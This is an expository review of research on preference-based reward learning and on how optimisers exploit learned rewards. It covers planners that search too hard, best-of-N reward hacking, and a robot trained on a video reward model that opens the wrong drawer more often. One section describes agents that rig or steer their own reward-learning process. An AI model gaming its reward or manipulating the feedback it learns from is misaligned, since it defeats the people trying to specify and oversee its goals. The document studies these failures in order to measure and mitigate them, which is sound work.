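*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why carefully chosen questions often do little better than random ones. PEBBLE draws its clips from everything the agent has done so far. A clip from early in training may improve the reward model overall by covering behaviour that the agent has since abandoned, but it does little to help the agent with its current difficulty.

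Hu and colleagues studied an agent that had to cross a ten-by-ten square to reach a goal. Both random and disagreement-based selection often picked clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. Limiting the questions to recent clips made the agent learn faster. The resulting reward differed from the true one and penalised detours more heavily.

For their main tests, Hu and colleagues chose random clips from the ten most recent trajectories. They also took half of the policy's training data from those trajectories, so that the agent practised where the reward model was most accurate. The method used one reward model instead of three and outperformed PEBBLE on six simulated locomotion tasks, with five runs of each. Performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history. Asking questions about recent clips helped on its own, but the full improvement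 also required the change to the policy's training data.

On two four-legged tasks, the agent initially did better than one trained on the true reward, but stopped improving after the questions ended. This is consistent with the reward model being accurate near the agent's current behaviour and less reliable elsewhere. While questions continue, the reward model can stay accurate as the agent's behaviour changes. A reward model trained this way may work poorly for a new agent that behaves differently, which is how the frozen Atari reward models failed.

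### When the agent's own clips are not enough

Asking only about current behaviour works badly if the agent is stuck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show this in a small grid world where an agent must water tomatoes. The true reward gives points for the first visit to each tomato. The handwritten reward also gives points for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered when they aren't. The simulated labels followed the true reward, apart from occasional random errors.

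One method started from the handwritten reward and learned a correction to it from preferences between clips of its own policy. The agent headed for the sprinkler. Some trajectories passed more of the three tomatoes on the way, and the labeller preferred those. The reward model raised its scores for that part of the grid, the agent returned there, and the next comparisons covered the same area. The agent never explored the tomatoes in the top half, and the preferences could all be correct without providing any information about them.

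Learning the whole reward from comparisons produced a different failure. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had been trained on many pairs in which visiting more tomatoes was better, so it gave points every time the agent entered a tomato's square. The agent stayed in a single square and kept collecting points. More comparisons improved the agent's performance for a while, but performance fell again in later rounds. Small changes to the learned reward caused large changes in behaviour, and each new behaviour determined what the labeller saw next.

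In the tomato world, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, takes 19 trajectories each from the current policy and a reference policy and compares each trajectory from one with every trajectory from the other, which gives 361 comparisons per round. If the current policy exploits the sprinkler while the reference policy waters tomatoes, the comparison directly shows that the handwritten reward ranks the two in the wrong order.

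When the method learns its correction $g$ to the handwritten reward, it adds a penalty to the usual preference loss:

- $g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2$ if the handwritten reward already ranks the two trajectories correctly
- $g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$ if it ranks them incorrectly

In the second case, there is an extra penalty for raising the score of the preferred trajectory, but not for lowering the score of the rejected one. Without these penalties, the reward model gave high scores to the path of the reference policy, which watered only a few tomatoes. The agent then copied that path and ignored the other side of the grid.

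One well-chosen question can make many others unnecessary, as an example adapted from the paper shows. Suppose an agent chooses one of 100 boxes. The handwritten reward ranks box 1 first and box 100 second, but box 100 is actually best and box 2 is next. The reference policy always chooses box 2. The method asks the labeller to compare boxes 1 and 2. The labeller prefers box 2, so the score for box 1 falls and the agent now chooses box 100. A random pair would include box 1 with probability 2/100, so random selection would need 50 questions on average to make the same correction.

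The method can also stop too early. If box 50 were the best but the handwritten reward undervalued it, the agent would move to box 100. Box 100 is better than the reference, and the handwritten reward also ranks it higher, so the comparisons would not lead the method to try box 50.

Across the tomato world and three larger simulations, no competing method did better than reward repair after the first round of comparisons. Reward repair still did well when the reference policy was random, so the reference mainly needs to provide a contrast. New policies trained on the repaired rewards also performed reliably, although performance in the glucose-control task eventually declined with longer training.

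Even with PEBBLE's initial exploration added, the method that learned the whole reward matched the early results of reward repair only in traffic control. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that wide exploration is less useful when most behaviour is bad. For example, comparing many harmful insulin treatments may reveal little about a good one.

These results don't necessarily contradict the case for asking about recent behaviour. In many locomotion tasks, small improvements in movement can guide the agent's learning. But a policy that stands at the sprinkler produces no clips of the tomatoes it ignores, so the labeller also needs to see some behaviour that this policy doesn't produce.

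### Feedback that depends on past behaviour

A labeller's standards may also change as the agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

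The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well in its first two attempts, depending on the group. In the third attempt, the dog in every group took the acceptable route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that attempt.

| Behaviour in the first two attempts | Mean feedback on the same step |
|---|---:|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
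| Good | −10.8 |

On average, people rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback over time, but this could have been due to fatigue. Fatigue doesn't easily explain why one group rewarded the same step that the others punished.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback as an advantage measured against the agent's *current* policy, not against perfect play as in the regret model:

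$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here, $V^\pi(s)$ is the agent's expected return if it continues as it does now, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is its expected return if it takes action $a$ first. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about 5 when the agent almost always takes the worst action, but about −5 when it almost always takes the best. The best action's advantage shrinks from about 10 to 0 as the agent adopts it.

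A program that treats such feedback as a fixed reward may wrongly count silence as a lower reward when a trainer stops praising a behaviour that the agent has mastered. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) notes that ignoring how people give feedback can cause an agent to forget what it has learned. COACH, an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, instead uses each piece of feedback to make the action more or less likely, and leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer is silent. They used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot.

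Pairwise comparisons avoid part of this problem. If two clips start in the same situation and a labeller judges both against the same policy, the baseline $V^\pi(s)$ cancels:

$$A^\pi(s,a_1) - A^\pi(s,a_2) = Q^\pi(s,a_1) - Q^\pi(s,a_2).$$

But $Q^\pi$ still depends on what the agent will do next. A labeller might prefer that a clumsy robot slide a full glass along the table, and later prefer that it lift the glass once its grip has improved. A reward model trained on both preferences would have contradictory labels for the same pair of clips, although each label was reasonable when the labeller gave it.

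### Agents that can influence what they learn to want

If an agent's actions affect the answers it receives, it may be able to get more reward by steering those answers towards an easier goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward while maximising it. In its main example, an agent asks a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and the father is closer than the mother.

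A reward-learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward it learns on average. For example, if an agent learns its goal by asking a parent, and the mother always says "banker" while the father always says "doctor", the agent can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. In an *uninfluenceable* process, the right reward depends only on facts about the world. The agent's actions can reveal those facts but can't change which reward is right.

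A process can be unriggable but still open to influence. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it presses the button, white and black are equally likely to be the side that has to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent presses the button because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

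The researchers trained agents in a small grid world containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. They treated the mother's answer as correct. A second agent used a *counterfactual* rule, under which the right reward is whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her.

| What the parents say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
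|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes four moves asking a question whose answer it can already predict, because "banker" becomes its official goal only if it asks. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would give it the less rewarding goal, whereas without an answer it has an even chance of each. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, although he disagrees with the mother half the time.

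The usual training loop gives an agent less reason to try to influence future labels, because it trains the policy on the current learned reward as if that reward were fixed. The policy still affects those labels by determining which clips people see, but training doesn't directly reward it for doing so. The incentive would be stronger for an agent that planned across updates to its reward model and could predict how its behaviour would affect them.

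Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. But the Atari experiments relied on continued human feedback to limit reward hacking. The counterfactual rule removes the agent's incentive to steer the answers, but designers have to specify in advance whose answer matters and what counts as asking. In the grid world, the agent asked by stepping onto the mother's square.

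## Planners that search too hard against a learned reward

A planner can exploit mistakes in a learned reward without training, because it runs a new search for high-scoring actions at every time step. Bakshi and Bose measured how much harm this search does when the reward model is learned from human comparisons. Their planner starts from a *cloned policy*, which imitates recorded behaviour, and tries to improve on it. On one task with human labels, the planner earned 76% less true reward than the cloned policy did on its own.

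### How the planner chooses an action

The planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI). At every time step it averages 256 noisy variations of the cloned policy's 20-step plan, with weights proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$, and carries out the first action. A lower *temperature* $\lambda$ means harder search, because higher-scoring plans get more of the weight. If one plan scores a point more than another, its weight is 1.4 times as large at a temperature of 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle, and $e^{100}$ times as large at 0.01, which they call hard. At 0.01 the planner in effect follows the top-scoring plan. At a very high temperature all plans get the same weight, and the planner doesn't search at all.

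In the main experiments, the planner simulated its plans with the task's exact physics, so it couldn't fail by mispredicting a movement. As a control, the researchers ran the same planner with the true reward.

### What harder search did

For HalfCheetah and Hopper, the reward models learned from 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. For a simulated robot arm, a program labelled the clips, making occasional errors, and the two researchers also labelled some without knowing which clip had the higher true return. The table gives average true returns.

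| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search, learned reward | Hard search, learned reward | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

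HalfCheetah is the clearest case. Harder search lowered its return from 480 to 262 when the planner used the learned reward but raised it from 884 to 980 when it used the true one, so the learned reward caused the drop. Hopper is less clear, because harder search also lowered its return with the true reward, from 575 to 396. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead, and a plan that scores well over 20 steps can still make the robot fall later.

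With the 300 human labels, hard search opened the drawer in none of its 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. In a recorded run, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. With synthetic labels, the arm lifted its hand into a corner of the workspace that the training data did not cover and stayed there.

Search against a learned reward sometimes helped. On a window-opening task, hard search raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, whatever the number of labels. Harder search also raised the return on the drawer task, from 899 to 948, once there were 2,000 synthetic labels. With the same number of labels, it still lowered the return on the plate task from 977 to 319.

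The researchers also checked whether the failure depended on planning with exact physics or on giving the reward model measurements instead of images. When the planner used a learned model of the physics, harder search still lowered the drawer return from 842 to 650. A reward model that scored camera images predicted held-out comparisons about as well as the original, but hard search against it opened the drawer in only one of ten runs.

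### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The reward model for the drawer task, trained with 500 labels, predicted 88% of held-out comparisons correctly. But its scores for the planner's 256 proposals were almost uncorrelated with their true returns (a correlation of 0.07).

The labelled clips came from runs with noise levels ranging from none to high, so many pairs contrasted good behaviour with bad. The planner's proposals are all variations of one competent plan, so ranking them requires finer distinctions. A reward model can still do better on the proposals than on the labelled data. Hopper's had a correlation with the true reward of 0.66 on the planner's proposals, but just 0.08 on individual steps in the labelled data.

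The human labels make the point more sharply. They agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that the person could decide, and the resulting reward model had the highest held-out accuracy of any in the study, at 97%. But the person had answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 pairs. To find out whether this mattered, Bakshi and Bose replaced the person's labels with the true order:

- With all 300 pairs in true order, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs.
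- Dropping 55 random pairs gave the same result.
- Dropping the 55 pairs that the person couldn't decide meant that the drawer never opened.

The undecided pairs contained information about small differences, which the planner needed to choose between similar plans. Neither wrong answers nor the smaller number of labels explains the failure. Held-out accuracy omits these pairs if it counts only decided comparisons, so a labeller who skips the hard pairs can make a reward model look better than it is.

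### How far the planner moves from its proposals

Lowering the temperature and sampling more plans both allow the planner to favour a few plans more strongly. To measure this, let $w_i$ be the weight of plan $i$ compared with equal weighting. If every $w_i$ is 1, there is no search. For $N$ plans, the distance moved is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}.$$

This is the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. If the planner chooses the single best of 256 plans, that plan has weight 256 and the rest have weight 0, so $s = \sqrt{255}$, or about 16. If it shares the weight equally among the best 64, each of those has weight 4 and the rest have weight 0, so $s = \sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7.

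An error in the reward model does no harm if it raises the scores of all plans by the same amount. What matters is how much the error varies between plans, measured by its standard deviation $\sigma_e$. Let the *gain* be the rise in average return over weighting all plans equally. Lemma 1 of the paper states that

$$|\text{true gain} - \text{predicted gain}| \le \sigma_e\, s.$$

The possible loss therefore grows in proportion to the distance moved. Suppose the learned scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma_e$ is 0.5.

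| Plans that share the weight | Distance $s$ | Predicted gain | Largest possible shortfall | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 8.0 | −5.2 |
| Best 64 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Best 128 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A shortfall of 8 is possible even when the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.5. If the reward model overrates one of 256 plans by 8 and scores the rest correctly, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and hard search will pick the overrated plan. Sampling more plans weakens the guarantee. Choosing the best of 1,024 plans increases the distance moved to 32, but raises the expected top score only from 2.8 to 3.2.

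The best guarantee comes from the weights

$$w_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\text{score}_i-c}{\lambda}\right),$$

with $c$ set so that the weights average 1. Plans that score below $c$ get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to how far they exceed it. The planner then chooses the temperature so that $\lambda s = \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is its estimate of $\sigma_e$. If $\sigma$ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores themselves, errors could account for all the differences between plans. No search can then guarantee a gain, and the rule gives every plan the same weight.

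This bound tightens one from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), in which Huang, Block and colleagues studied language models that generate many answers and return the one with the highest learned reward. They proved that this procedure gets worse once the number of answers is large enough, and proposed a rule based on the chi-squared divergence that avoids this decline.

Errors are rarely arranged in the worst possible way, so the rule gives up some real gains. Bakshi and Bose tested it on proposals from 2,042 situations, using the true size of the errors, and it never lost. Hard search gained more on average in ten of 13 settings, but in its worst situation in each setting it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of return. An arm that plans 150 times in a run has many chances to meet such a situation.

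The lemma also covers only a single choice between plans. In the plate task, the plans that hard search chose were better than the average plan during their 20 steps, and the loss came from what happened afterwards. Choosing more carefully between 20-step plans doesn't directly prevent that loss.

Across a whole run, true return varied with the distance the planner moved much as the bound suggests, although the researchers measured this distance as the square root of the KL divergence. HalfCheetah's return peaked at a distance of about 1.2, roughly how far the planner moves when it shares the weight among the best 61 of 256 plans. On the plate, and on the drawer with 500 labels, any search reduced the return. The exponential and chi-squared weights performed similarly at equal distances, so the chi-squared weights mostly help by moving the planner less.

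### Remedies and where they failed

A common remedy is to train several reward models and distrust plans on which they disagree. In the *cautious ensemble*, the planner scores each plan by the average of five models' scores minus one standard deviation. Another remedy adjusts the temperature automatically. The last method in the table uses the rule from the previous section and estimates the errors from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals. All returns are averages.

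| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Hard search, no remedy | Cautious ensemble | Automatic temperature | Calibrated on 100 pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah, crowd workers | 412 | 262 | 295 | 521 | 357 |
| Hopper, crowd workers | 502 | 356 | 374 | 569 | 539 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 504 | 801 | 650 | 840 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 216 | 261 | 262 | 852 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 436 | 406 | 662 | 959 |

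The cautious ensemble worked well only on the drawer task with synthetic labels. Bakshi and Bose suggest that in this case the planner reached unfamiliar situations, where the five models gave different scores. With human labels, the models mostly made the same mistake, so there was little disagreement to penalise. All five had trained on the same comparisons, and their disagreement underestimated the true errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

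Calibration replaces this disagreement with a direct test. Before the robot starts work, a labeller ranks 100 pairs of proposals, and the experimenters count the share $a$ that the reward model puts in the same order. If scores and true returns jointly follow a bell curve, the correlation between them is

$$\rho = \sin\big(\pi(a-\tfrac{1}{2})\big),$$

and the estimated error $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the standard deviation of the scores. Agreement on 75 pairs gives a correlation of 0.71, so the planner searches moderately. Agreement on 50 gives zero, and it stops searching.

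The calibrated planner opened the drawer and moved the plate in every run. With the human-labelled reward model, it succeeded by not searching at all. It beat the cloned policy in only one of the five settings, Hopper, and in the other four the robot would have done better without a planner. Its caution also lost it some of the benefit of search on the window task. Calibration is therefore good at preventing disasters, but these results don't show that it makes planning against a learned reward worthwhile.

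The calibration in the table used rankings by true return, which is unknown for a real robot. When one researcher ranked the 100 pairs instead, and the planner used the reward model trained on that researcher's labels, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. The researcher and the reward model made some of the same mistakes, so their agreement was misleading. The researcher had also marked about 70% of the pairs as ties, so the pairs that counted were mainly easy ones. With either a correction for the ties or the other researcher's rankings, the drawer opened in all ten runs again.

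Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most on the drawer task. The researchers trained a reward model on 250 synthetic comparisons, ran the planner with it, and collected another 250 comparisons from those runs. Hard search then scored 834, against 504 when all 500 comparisons came from the original data. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, better than the cloned policy and about as good as using 2,000 comparisons from the original data.

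Tien and colleagues had tried new labels of this kind with their assistive robots, and they failed, perhaps because those robots had to unlearn bad behaviour, whereas a planner uses a corrected reward at its next step. But the labels on the planner's behaviour were synthetic and covered one task, so it isn't clear that a person could supply them. Someone who can't tell similar plans apart would have the same difficulty with these clips.

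The rest of the evidence has similar limits. All the tasks were simulated, the reward models were small networks, and most results are averages over ten runs. The human labels for the arm covered only two tasks and came from the two researchers themselves. The researchers state in the preprint that they used Claude, an AI model, for the experiment code, derivations and writing, and that they reviewed all of it.

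### Choosing the best of several actions

Larger robot models often use a simpler kind of search called *best-of-N*, which samples $N$ actions and carries out the one with the highest score. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a model that turns camera images and written instructions into actions. The reward model was trained on 20 million synthetic comparisons, each favouring the action closer to an expert's. Choosing actions this way raised the success rate by 25 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks with a real robot arm and by 9 points in simulation.

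These results show that search against a learned score can help when the score is good enough. The real-robot figure comes from 40 trials per method. Kwok and colleagues also calculated that sampling 10,000 actions could reduce the chosen action's error by 59% if the scoring were perfect. With V-GPS, an older learned scorer, the robot did worse in simulation than it did without selecting among sampled actions.

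Bakshi and Bose found the same danger on a smaller scale. They used a reward model trained on 500 comparisons to choose among noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. With 16 copies, the return on the drawer task was 530, compared with 755 when they carried out one noisy action without choosing. With 2,000 comparisons, choosing helped at every number of copies they tried.

According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, researchers have barely studied how far a robot can optimise a learned score before the score stops tracking the task. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues approached this question by adding errors to a physics simulator that scored actions for safety and progress. Their score wasn't learned from preferences, but they could control exactly how wrong it was.

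Across 60 simulated tasks, choosing from 75 actions instead of taking the first one raised the share of runs completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulator and to 49.8% with an accurate one. Search therefore still helped slightly on average, but it did serious harm on some tasks. When the robot had to hand over a soda and the simulator had the positions of objects wrong, success fell from five of ten runs when choosing from five actions to one of ten when choosing from 75. The researchers picked this task because it showed the effect.

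More candidates also gave the robot's planner more chances to find an unsafe action that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe. In one test, the planner first discarded every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. It still chose an unsafe action 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. A safety filter can't catch these actions if it relies on the same faulty predictions.

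Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing at random among the candidates, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. When the simulator exaggerated the arm's movements, this raised the safe completion rate from 47.8% to 52.2%. Always taking the top-scoring action gave a lower rate than 52.2% even with an accurate simulator, so random choice may do more than reduce the effect of simulator errors. It may also help because the score covered only the next five steps, so the top-scoring action may not be the best one even when the simulator's prediction is right.

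### Penalties and bonuses for uncertainty

The cautious ensemble penalises disagreement between reward models, but there are other ways to detect a score that may be unreliable. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers from a language model. The network's predictions are worse for unusual answers, and the method subtracts its error from the learned reward.

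On school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 512 answers by learned reward alone gave an accuracy of 71.5%, below a peak of 79.3% with fewer answers. Adding the penalty raised accuracy with 512 answers to 81.1%. On a harder set of reasoning problems, accuracy with 512 answers was 1.7% by learned reward alone, 11.0% with the penalty, and 22.1% when Yu and colleagues ignored the learned reward and chose the most typical answer. On these harder problems, as with the drawer's human-labelled reward model, choosing by the learned score was worse than ignoring it.

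Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with two kinds of disagreement, between value estimates and between people who rate the action:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$ measure the two kinds of disagreement, and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. In a small grid world, the penalty cut visits to squares with a misleading reward from about 4,290 to 274. The evidence is weak because the raters were three simple programs, and one of them gave erratic ratings on exactly those squares, so their disagreement already identified the squares to avoid. The formula also raises negative values when it should lower them. A value of −10 with a divisor of 5 becomes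 −2, which looks better than a −3 with no uncertainty.

Uncertainty can instead be a reason to try a plan, if a labeller will see the result. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that adds a bonus for disagreement while it is still collecting comparisons. If the reward model overrates a plan, trying it produces clips whose labels can correct the mistake. Across ten simulated robot-arm tasks with synthetic labels, average success during training was 76.1%, against 62.6% for a version with neither the bonus nor the matching method of choosing questions. When the labels run out, the robot stops planning and uses an ordinary trained policy.

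Bakshi and Bose tested a planner inspired by UBP2 after labelling had ended, when nobody would correct its mistakes. The planner repeatedly kept its highest-scoring plans and sampled new ones around them, and it added a bonus for disagreement. On the plate task, its return was 68 and it failed all ten runs. It still failed without the bonus, which suggests that the main cause was the strength of its search. With the true reward, it was the best optimiser they tried.

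## Robots that succeed more often and also open the wrong drawer

Most of the failures described so far showed up as poor performance on the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a typical case, in which an agent was trained on scores from an off-the-shelf vision-language model. The model often gave a reward before the task was complete, so the learned reward rose during training even though the agent never succeeded.

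The success rate is not always such a clear warning. In *CriticHack*, a preprint from October 2026, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which it failed and pulled open the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points.

### Two reward models that score video

The study used two reward models, Robometer and RoboReward. Both are vision-language models that score a video of a robot against a written instruction, but only one learned from comparisons.

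In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings. The model has three outputs: the robot's progress at each frame, whether the task is complete, and which of two recordings follows the instruction better. Software built the pairs for the third output without anyone labelling them. It matched a success with a failure at the same task, a recording of the right task with one of a different task, or a normal recording with one that partly runs backwards. Some pairs came from progress scores that people had given to single recordings.

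Luo and colleagues used only the task-completion output, which is trained on labels for single frames. The comparisons affect this output indirectly, through the network that all three outputs share. But the comparisons clearly affect the model's scores. When Liang and colleagues added them to a version trained only on progress, the average gap in final reward between successful and failed attempts grew from 0.08 to 0.24.

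*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained its model on 45,072 examples, each a video with a score from 1 to 5, and used no comparisons. Most of the original videos showed successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions that the robot had not carried out. Other scores came from people who rated robot attempts.

The drawer experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about learning from human comparisons. It is mainly useful for showing what optimisation does to a learned score, whatever its source. The two models are also not fully independent, because Robometer's training data include RoboReward's and both build on the Qwen3-VL family.

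### Opening the middle drawer

The robot's policy had learned by imitating 167 demonstrations. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if it fell short of that and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. In 512 test attempts before further training, the robot succeeded 88 times, opened the wrong drawer 72 times and failed in some other way 352 times.

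Each training run then used 5,040 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received eight video frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimated probability of success was the reward. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same starting policy on the simulator's own completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer is open.

| Reward used for training | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
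|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 points more with Robometer than with the completion signal (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). They clearly increased in all five Robometer runs, and three more runs with each of these two rewards gave similar results.

The success figure includes some unwanted behaviour. Success rose by 10.0 points over all eight Robometer runs, but in about half of the extra successes the robot opened the upper drawer as well as the middle one. With the completion signal, it did this in about a quarter of the extra successes.

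One possible objection is that Liang and colleagues recommend using Robometer differently, by rewarding progress at every step and ending the attempt once the model detects success. Luo and colleagues trained on the total reward from that recipe, but gave it all at the end of the attempt. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.1 points and success by 5.7.

They also tested the policies on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row below covers 120 attempts, and the trained policies come from three training runs per reward.

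| Policy | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training on a reward | 13 (10.8%) | 10 (8.3%) |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 (17.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Trained on the completion signal | 24 (20.0%) | 12 (10.0%) |

On the physical robot, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than the completion policies (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0) and 15.8 points more often than the starting policy (6.6 to 25.8). They also succeeded 6.7 points more often than the starting policy, but that interval includes zero (−2.5 to 15.9). The evidence that the side effect grew is therefore stronger than the evidence that performance improved.

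### Why both outcomes grew

Under the KL-penalised solution given at the start, training multiplies the probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is its score and $\tau$ is the price of moving away from the starting policy. Grouping the attempts by outcome gives

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\tau} \text{ within the outcome}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\tau} \text{ over all attempts}}.$$

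When $\tau$ is large, $e^{r/\tau}$ is close to $1 + r/\tau$. The fraction is then above one exactly when the outcome's average score is higher than the average over all attempts, so an outcome can become more common even if another outcome scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies this condition to language models that endorse users' false beliefs.

The robot's starting shares were 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-drawer failures and 68.8% other failures. Suppose every success scores 0.9, every wrong-drawer failure 0.7 and every other failure 0.1. The average is 0.32, so the first two outcomes both score above it. The formula gives these shares:

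| Strength of optimisation | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.8% |
| $\tau = 1$ | 28.8% | 19.3% | 51.8% |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | 42.4% | 23.3% | 34.3% |
| $\tau = 0.2$ | 72.8% | 21.9% | 5.3% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |

At first, successes and wrong-drawer failures both replace the low-scoring failures. Wrong-drawer failures start to decline only when the policy's average score passes 0.7, because by then most of the policy's other attempts are successes.

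Robometer's real scores make that later decline less likely, because wrong-drawer failures scored almost as high as successes. On the starting policy's attempts, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts.

The effect also depends on the starting policy, so the same reward model can make side effects worse in a weak policy but reduce them in a strong one. With the invented scores above, a robot that already succeeded in 80% of attempts and had each kind of failure in 10% would have an average score of 0.80. Wrong-drawer failures would score below that average, so training would make them rarer.

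If wrong-drawer failures get the highest scores, strong optimisation can make them replace successes too. This happened when Luo and colleagues trained a much simpler policy, which only chose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that determined the robot's movements. In two training runs with one algorithm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts in the first run and from 14 to 53 in the second. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, respectively. Measuring the success rate would have revealed this problem, but not the one in the main experiment.

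In the wider set of experiments with these simpler policies, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 training runs. The formula's predicted changes in these failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. The formula is less exact for the full policy because it only accounts for changes in how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, and training can also create new ones. For the eight Robometer runs on the drawer task, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, and the actual rise was 10.2 points.

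### Why overall accuracy looked good

A common way to test a reward model is to calculate its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850.

That figure combines two very different results. Against other failures, successes had an AUROC of 0.914. Against wrong-drawer failures, they had 0.539, which is barely better than guessing. Since 352 of the 424 failures were of the other kind, the combined figure is

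$$\frac{352 \times 0.914 + 72 \times 0.539}{424} = 0.850.$$

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

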